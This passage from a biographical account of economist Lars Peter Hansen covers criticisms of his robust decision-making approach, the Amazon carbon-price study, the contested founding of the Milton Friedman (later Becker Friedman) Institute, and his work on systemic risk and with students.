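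This work also responds to the objection that investors in the long-run risk model know too much. Hansen told Clement that he wanted to avoid such criticisms while keeping effects of a similar size. In his version, investors demand a premium partly because long-run growth is hard to measure.

### Objections to the approach

Sims, Hansen's former supervisor, was an early critic. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he argued that a rational decision maker should put probabilities on the competing models and average over them. He warned that preparing for the worst case can lead to inconsistent choices, and that the worst case may be a belief nobody would defend if they saw it written down.

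Someone offered the gamble, for example, acts as if the outcome that pays nothing had a 73% chance. If they are offered the reverse gamble, which pays 10 in that outcome and 0 in the other, they act as if the same outcome had a 27% chance. They value each gamble at 3.8, although the two together pay 10 for certain.

Hansen has responded to part of the criticism. Assunção, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, recommend calculating the worst-case probabilities for each size of penalty and judging whether they are plausible. In problems like theirs, the robust choice is also the best choice for someone who fully believes the worst case, so a reader can examine that belief and reject it. This deals with the danger of hidden, absurd beliefs but doesn't remove the inconsistency between one decision and the next. Defenders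 of the approach accept that inconsistency because they think Ellsberg's bettors are reasonable.

A researcher who can set θ freely can explain almost any premium. In 2003, Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed limiting the choice according to how hard it would be to tell the worst case from the benchmark. The researcher imagines many samples from both models, all as long as the real data series, and uses a likelihood ratio to guess which model produced each sample. The share of wrong guesses is the detection error probability. If it is 50%, the data can't separate the models, and if it is near zero, people would have noticed long ago that the worst case was false.

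With ten past draws of the gamble, the error probability for θ = 10 is about 22%, so the fear is reasonable. With fifty draws it is about 4%, and the fear is hard to defend. For the investor who fears that growth is 0.76 points lower, fifty years of data give about 9%, which is near the edge of what Hansen and Sargent would usually consider plausible. Doubt can thus do a good deal to explain the equity premium, but much more doubt would be hard to reconcile with the data. The acceptable error rate is still a matter of judgment, but people can discuss it without knowing the model, whereas the same θ can mean mild doubt in one model and extreme doubt in another.

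Andrew Levin and John Williams (2003) raised a different objection. In most of this work, policymakers start from a single reference model and guard against small departures from it. But central banks must choose among models that disagree about basic matters, such as whether people consider the future when they set prices. Levin and Williams showed that an interest rate rule designed to be robust around one model can perform very badly in another.

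Hansen and Sargent later replaced the single benchmark with a set of structured models, each of which has some scientific or economic reasoning behind it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, put this version on a formal footing, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published their article in 2025. Let Q be the set of structured models, p any probability distribution, and R(p‖q) the relative entropy of p with respect to a model q. The value of an action is

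min over p of { expected utility under p + θ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

The penalty depends on the distance from p to the nearest structured model. The decision maker can get the same answer by finding the robust value under each structured model in Q and taking the lowest.

Suppose the structured models for the gamble put the chance of the bad outcome anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A cautious person who is sure that the true chance is in this range values the gamble at 4.0, its expected utility when the chance is 0.6. If they also suspect that every model in the range is wrong, and θ = 10, the value drops to 2.9. The drop from 5 to 4 reflects ambiguity, and the further drop to 2.9 reflects fear of misspecification.

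Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived the rule from axioms about preferences. They start by ranking one action above another if it has the higher robust value under every structured model. Many pairs of actions can't be ranked this way, because one does better under some models and worse under others. Their axioms rank these pairs cautiously, which yields the formula above. The result shows that someone can be averse to both misspecification and ambiguity without having arbitrary preferences. It doesn't determine how large θ should be, and it won't persuade anyone who, like Sims, wants a single set of probabilities.

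Using a set of models addresses Levin and Williams's concern only in part. A central bank can now include models that truly disagree, but no decision rule can guarantee that a good policy exists. Levin and Williams tried both averaging over models and preparing for the worst one. They found interest rate rules that worked acceptably in every model only if the central bank cared substantially about stabilizing output as well as inflation.

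### Hansen's views on policy

Hansen ended his Nobel lecture by suggesting that when policymakers don't fully understand a complex problem, "perhaps it is the simpler policies that are more prudent". When Clement asked about this in 2015, Hansen compared it to Milton Friedman's case for simple monetary rules. Friedman argued that monetary policy works with long and variable delays, which Hansen reads as a warning against pretending to know the details. A simple policy may do fairly well under several models, while an elaborate one may depend on a single model being right. Hansen added that he had no proof of this and that some simple rules are bad. Complicated policies can also create uncertainty, a point he made about bank regulation in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Names Faces and Ideas, Part 1*, a conversation with the economist Kevin Murphy.

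Hansen told Clement that policymakers feel pressure to give the public a precise rationale, and that some economists who want influence supply it with "incredible certitude". He thinks this overstates what anyone knows. He observed that many policymakers, in private, informally ask how a course of action would work under different models, and he considers that a reasonable way to decide.

Hansen thinks uncertainty about climate change can be a reason to act, since by the time better knowledge arrives it may be very costly or impossible to intervene. He disagrees with people who resist admitting the uncertainty because they fear the public will take it as a reason to do nothing. He has kept to this position. In April 2026 he gave the Bradley Lecture at the University of Georgia on robust decisions under ambiguity. The program in the university's *Uncertainty Quantification for Robust Decision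 Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) also listed a short after-dinner talk called "Why Uncertainty Can be a Call to Action".

Suppose the gamble in the earlier example is to wait, with an even chance of severe damage, and the safe option is to cut emissions now. Doubt then favors cutting. But if cutting emissions is the gamble and the status quo is safe, the same calculation favors waiting. The argument for early action on climate therefore depends on the judgment that the worst case is worse under inaction than under early action.

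### Carbon prices in the Brazilian Amazon

Assunção and colleagues applied these ideas to land use in a paper forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They divided the Brazilian Amazon into 1,043 sites, each about 67.5 kilometers across. Given a price for carbon emissions, a planner decides how much of each site to use for cattle and how much to leave or return to forest. The answer depends on how much carbon the forest at each site can hold and how much its pasture can earn, and researchers have only estimates of both. The planner knows that these estimates may be wrong and applies the robust rule to them, whereas researchers would ordinarily check afterward how sensitive the results were to errors in the estimates.

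The researchers inferred how Brazil valued its forest in practice by finding the carbon price at which the planner would have cleared as much land between 1995 and 2008 as Brazil did. The price is $6.80 per ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent with full confidence in the estimates, and $2.80 with the strongest doubt they considered.

At the $6.80 price, farmland expands from 15% of the region to about 20% over thirty years, which some scientists estimate is enough to make parts of the rainforest unsustainable. The region releases 15 billion tons over that time. If other countries paid Brazil a further $25 for each ton of net capture, the planner would restore forest on a large scale, and the region would absorb 18 billion tons instead. Brazil would lose $360 billion in cattle output, in present value, but would gain $417 billion in payments and $221 billion in the value it places on the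 forest. After the costs of converting land, it would be $264 billion better off. Net emissions would fall by 33 billion tons, but the other countries would pay for only 18 billion, so they would pay less than $14 for each ton of reduction.

These figures assume full confidence in the estimates. Doubt about the estimates greatly changes the inferred price of carbon but has less effect on what a new payment would achieve, because the planner responds to the sum of the payment and Brazil's own valuation. With a $25 payment, that sum is $31.80 under full confidence and $27.80 under the strongest doubt. Random changes in cattle prices also make little difference.

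Assuming a single planner is bolder, because much of the deforestation is illegal and no single authority decides what happens to each site. Assunção and colleagues reply that clearing reflects what governments tolerate, and point out that Brazil cut deforestation by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012. That shows what a determined government can do in eight years, but the plan needs thirty, so the researchers add a bonding arrangement meant to leave Brazil with no incentive to clear restored forest again. They also count the full value of cattle sales as a loss, although some of the labor and capital could be used elsewhere, which overstates the cost of reforestation.

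Their planner never learns, because learning would make the calculation too demanding. A real government would discover within a decade how fast its new forests were growing, and it could start with a few sites partly to find out.

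## Founding and directing the Becker Friedman Institute

Hansen chaired Chicago's economics department from 1998 to 2002 and served as an editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*. In 2007 he began planning a research institute, which he then ran for most of its first nine years.

### A memorial to Milton Friedman

Milton Friedman taught at Chicago for thirty years and won the Nobel economics prize in 1976. Other economists admired his research on household spending and on the causes of inflation. The public knew him better as a campaigner for free markets, and many people remembered that he had met the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1975 and advised him on inflation.

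After Friedman died in November 2006, the university's president, Robert Zimmer, asked seven professors of economics, business and law to plan an institute in Friedman's honor. Hansen chaired the committee, which also included the Nobel laureates Gary Becker, James Heckman and Robert Lucas, as well as John Cochrane, Kevin Murphy and Eric Posner. Becker (2008) recalled in *The Milton Friedman Institute* that universities usually name institutes after rich donors, but that Zimmer and the committee much preferred to name this one after a great economist.

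Hansen told the *Guardian* that Chicago's economics department was small compared with some rivals and that the institute was a chance to broaden it. He wanted visitors to stay long enough to run workshops together, so that specialists in different branches of economics would learn from one another.

In May 2008 the University of Chicago announced the Milton Friedman Institute and said the investment would be about $200 million. Half was for an endowment and the rest for buildings and other start-up costs. Most of the money was to come from donations. Donors who gave $1 million or $2 million could join a Milton Friedman Society and take part in workshops and lectures. The institute opened in July 2008 with Hansen as acting director.

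### The protest

In June 2008, 101 professors, about 8% of the faculty, sent a letter of protest to Zimmer and the provost, Thomas Rosenbaum. The two men met some of the signers later that month but stood by the plan. The critics then formed the Committee for Open Research on Economy and Society (CORES), led by Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religion, and Yali Amit, a statistician. By October about 170 professors had signed its petition.

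Many of them objected to the name. *True to the Highest Ideals of the University* (Vizvary 2015), the fullest account of the dispute, quotes Amit and Lincoln's argument that nobody could separate Friedman's scientific legacy from his political one. According to the letter, the "Chicago School" of economics had a bad reputation in much of the developing world, where colleagues often had to defend the university.

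The critics also thought the institute would assume its conclusions in advance. In its proposal, Hansen's committee had written that designing policy "without regard to market alternatives has adverse social consequences". CORES inferred that researchers would study how to privatize Social Security, the U.S. public pension system, without ever asking whether it should be privatized.

Lincoln feared that wealthy donors would get early information about economic policy and profit from it. Clifford Ando, a classicist, had heard of a precedent from former staff of a forecasting group affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. They told him that in the 1970s the group gave its quarterly forecasts to donors before it gave them to newspapers.

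Finally, the critics said that the faculty had never had a real say. Hansen told the Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper, that the faculty's elected Council of the Senate had approved the institute. But Lincoln, who was on the Council when Hansen presented the plan in February 2008, remembers no vote. According to Vizvary, Zimmer told the members that the plan was outside their jurisdiction because the institute would neither grant degrees nor appoint professors. The Council may have raised little opposition, but on this evidence it did not formally approve the institute.

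### The defense

Becker argued that Friedman had earned the honor through his teaching, his scientific work and his intellectual honesty. On Chile, he pointed out that Friedman spent six days there at the invitation of a private bank and turned down honorary degrees from two state universities. In his letter to Pinochet, Friedman urged cuts in public spending and slower growth of the money supply, but also severance pay for dismissed government workers and help for the poor. Becker added that the democratic governments that followed Pinochet kept most of the policies that Chicago-trained economists had introduced.

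Cochrane was more combative. In *Comments on the Milton Friedman Institute Protest letter* (2008), he called the letter "drivel" and wrote that the spread of markets had made billions of people in countries like China and India freer and richer. In October he replied more calmly in the Chicago Maroon, writing that donors never control research at Chicago and that its economists study Social Security from many angles, including how it redistributes income between generations. He also asked whether the critics wanted to bar every institute from policy questions or only this one.

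Heckman defended the fundraising as normal. Donors expect an institute to fulfill its stated mission, he said, and "very rarely do people fund pure knowledge". Hansen said that he and Zimmer had agreed at their first meeting that the institute could not do research for hire. He listed the department's prizes as evidence that other economists did not regard Chicago as a fringe group. He also defended Friedman's advice to Chile as an attempt to improve its economy, not an endorsement of Pinochet's politics. Hansen told Vizvary that he didn't know how to respond to critics who told him that Friedman was a symbol and that symbols don't have to rest on facts.

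The defenders had the better case on whether the institute's conclusions were fixed in advance. The disputed sentence in the proposal requires policymakers to consider markets, which is much weaker than requiring them to choose markets. The critics' concern about donors had more merit. Rosenbaum later conceded that it was a mistake to write the institute's website largely as a fundraising document.

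The university also caused some of the confusion about money, because it had originally announced the whole $200 million as its own investment. Critics believed it was giving economists that sum while other departments went short. Hansen explained that the figure was a fundraising goal, and Rosenbaum said the university's own initial commitment was smaller than what it gave its center for the study of gender.

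### The Senate meeting

CORES collected enough signatures to force a meeting of the University Senate, which consists of about 1,200 professors and administrators and rarely meets. On the eve of the meeting, Hansen and Heckman debated Amit and the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins on a panel organized by students, who could not attend the Senate.

The Senate met on October 15, 2008, with speakers limited to three minutes each. A faculty committee had ruled out a vote, although the Senate had held an advisory vote in the 1980s on divesting from South Africa. Lincoln thought the administration was staging a democratic process while controlling it tightly. Rosenbaum later argued against putting research centers to a vote because a majority could also use that power against unpopular work, such as the university's center for the study of race.

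After the meeting, the planners lengthened the name to the Milton Friedman Institute for Research in Economics, to make clear that the institute was not a political think tank. Hansen was happy to make the change if it eased people's fears. Lincoln welcomed it, but he and Amit still wanted Friedman's name removed.

When Hansen became the permanent director in 2009, Amit praised Hansen's research but told the Chicago Maroon that the university had originally planned to hire an outsider. Amit wondered who would move to Chicago to lead an institute named after Friedman. In May 2010, 111 people signed another protest, *Further Controversy over the University of Chicago's Milton Friedman Institute*, after learning that the university had hired architects to convert a former seminary for the institute.

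The argument over who should decide such matters lasted until 2012. One faculty committee concluded that the Council has authority only over programs that grant degrees or appoint professors. A second committee couldn't agree on what the university's statutes meant and produced two conflicting reports, both of which the Council ratified.

### What the institute did

In its first year the institute held workshops on the economics of the family, labor markets, economic development, and liquidity and bubbles in financial markets, according to the University of Chicago's *Lars Peter Hansen named founding director of Milton Friedman Institute*. Its visitors included Ernst Fehr of the University of Zurich, known for experiments showing that people care about fairness as well as their own gain. Later programs covered inequality, health care and early childhood.

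Hansen believes these events silenced the critics because they were nothing like what people had feared. Some opponents attended workshops and found them similar to the economics department's usual research. By 2014 even Lincoln thought the institute less dangerous than the original plan. "I still don't like it, but I can live with this," he told Vizvary.

This record is good evidence that the institute did not become a free-market think tank, but weaker evidence that donors did not influence its research. Fundraising fell far short of the goal, so the institute never had wealthy patrons on the scale critics expected. Donors can also influence research by funding some subjects and not others, which a list of conferences would not show.

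No program could satisfy people who thought Chicago economics itself was too narrow. Nik-Khah (2011), in *Chicago Neoliberalism and the Genesis of the Milton Friedman Institute (2006–2009)*, placed the institute in a long free-market tradition at the university and, by Vizvary's account, expected it to produce the same kind of research as the department. Critics who find Chicago economics too narrow would object to that similarity.

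### The Becker Friedman Institute

In June 2011 the university merged the institute with the Becker Center on Chicago Price Theory to form the Becker Friedman Institute for Research in Economics. Some people suspected that a shortage of money had prompted the merger. Rosenbaum said that the two centers had overlapping programs and were competing for donors. A $25 million gift that year supported the new institute's work across economics, law, business and public policy. Becker became the institute's chair and Hansen its research director.

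After Becker died in May 2014, Hansen became director and co-chair with Murphy. He set the research agenda and oversaw operations, while Murphy handled fundraising and public relations. That summer the institute and the economics department moved into the converted seminary, now called Saieh Hall after Alvaro Saieh, a trustee who helped pay for the renovation.

In the 2013–14 academic year, the institute hosted 32 visiting scholars and held 11 research conferences and 40 events for students and the public, according to the University of Chicago's *Profs. Lars Peter Hansen, Kevin Murphy to lead Becker Friedman Institute*. One of the conferences planned for the following fall brought economists and philosophers together to discuss ethics and welfare. Hansen also spoke at the institute's events outside the university, including one in New York where he told a Wall Street audience that "models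 are always wrong in some sense", according to Institutional Investor's *Economist Lars Peter Hansen Finds Fault with Economic Models*.

Hansen stepped down as director in 2017, and Michael Greenstone succeeded him on July 1. The Chicago Maroon noted that Greenstone is an environmental economist who had worked in the Obama administration and publicly supports some forms of environmental regulation. Erik Hurst replaced Greenstone in January 2024, and John List has since succeeded Hurst.

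### Macro Financial Modeling and systemic risk

Hansen's main research project at the institute grew out of the financial crisis of 2008. Most models that central banks used before the crisis gave banks and credit only a small role, so they were of little help when trouble in the mortgage market brought down large banks and then the economy. The central banks' research departments had to advise on policy immediately, so they patched their existing models. Hansen thought this was reasonable in an emergency, but he wanted academics to use their greater freedom to rethink the models.

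He and Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the Macro Financial Modeling project to do this. It brought together specialists in finance and in macroeconomics, two fields that had grown apart, and encouraged young researchers to work on both. Research directors from central banks came to its conferences and explained what they needed to know. Hansen told Clement that these exchanges helped determine which questions the researchers took up.

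One of the project's subjects was systemic risk, roughly the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread and disable the rest. Hansen observed that hardly anyone used the term before the crisis. Afterward it became a "grab bag" that people used to justify all kinds of intervention in financial markets. He doubts there will ever be a single measure of it, because a crisis can spread in several ways.

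Two hypothetical countries have ten banks each, and each bank can lose $5 million before it fails. In one country, each bank owes $6 million to the next in a chain. If the first bank fails and repays nothing, the second loses $6 million and fails too, and so on down the chain. In the other country, the banks owe each other nothing, but each holds $60 million of the same mortgage bonds. If one bank has to sell its bonds in a hurry and the price drops by 10%, every other bank loses $6 million at the same time.

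A regulator who measures only the loans between banks will see the danger only in the first country, and limiting those loans would help only that country. Hansen therefore wants economists to model each channel separately and then use data to find out which matter most. In 2015 he claimed only "limited progress" in learning where oversight of financial markets is crucial and where it does harm.

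Hansen's concern that complicated policies create uncertainty applies here too, and he told Clement that they also give regulators more discretion. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another crisis, is more than 800 pages long and left federal agencies to write hundreds of further rules, so banks spent years guessing what it would require. Simple rules have drawbacks too. If banks must hold the same capital against every loan, they have a reason to make riskier loans, which pay more interest.

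### Younger economists

Hansen now directs the Macro Finance Research Program at Chicago, which continues the work on links between financial markets and the wider economy. Training new researchers remains a large part of the program, as it has been throughout his career. He has served as the economics department's director of graduate studies and won a university award for graduate teaching. His curriculum vitae lists a full page of doctoral students he has advised.

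One of them is Amir Yaron, who developed the long-run risk model with Ravi Bansal and became governor of the Bank of Israel in 2018. Others helped found the Macro Finance Society, which supports research in the field, especially by younger scholars. After the 2013 prize was announced, former students held a conference for Hansen in Chicago before he left for Stockholm. He was pleased by how little their work resembled his, and told Clement that they "weren't like Lars Hansen clones". He said he had seldom told them what to work on but had tried to convince them to take models seriously.
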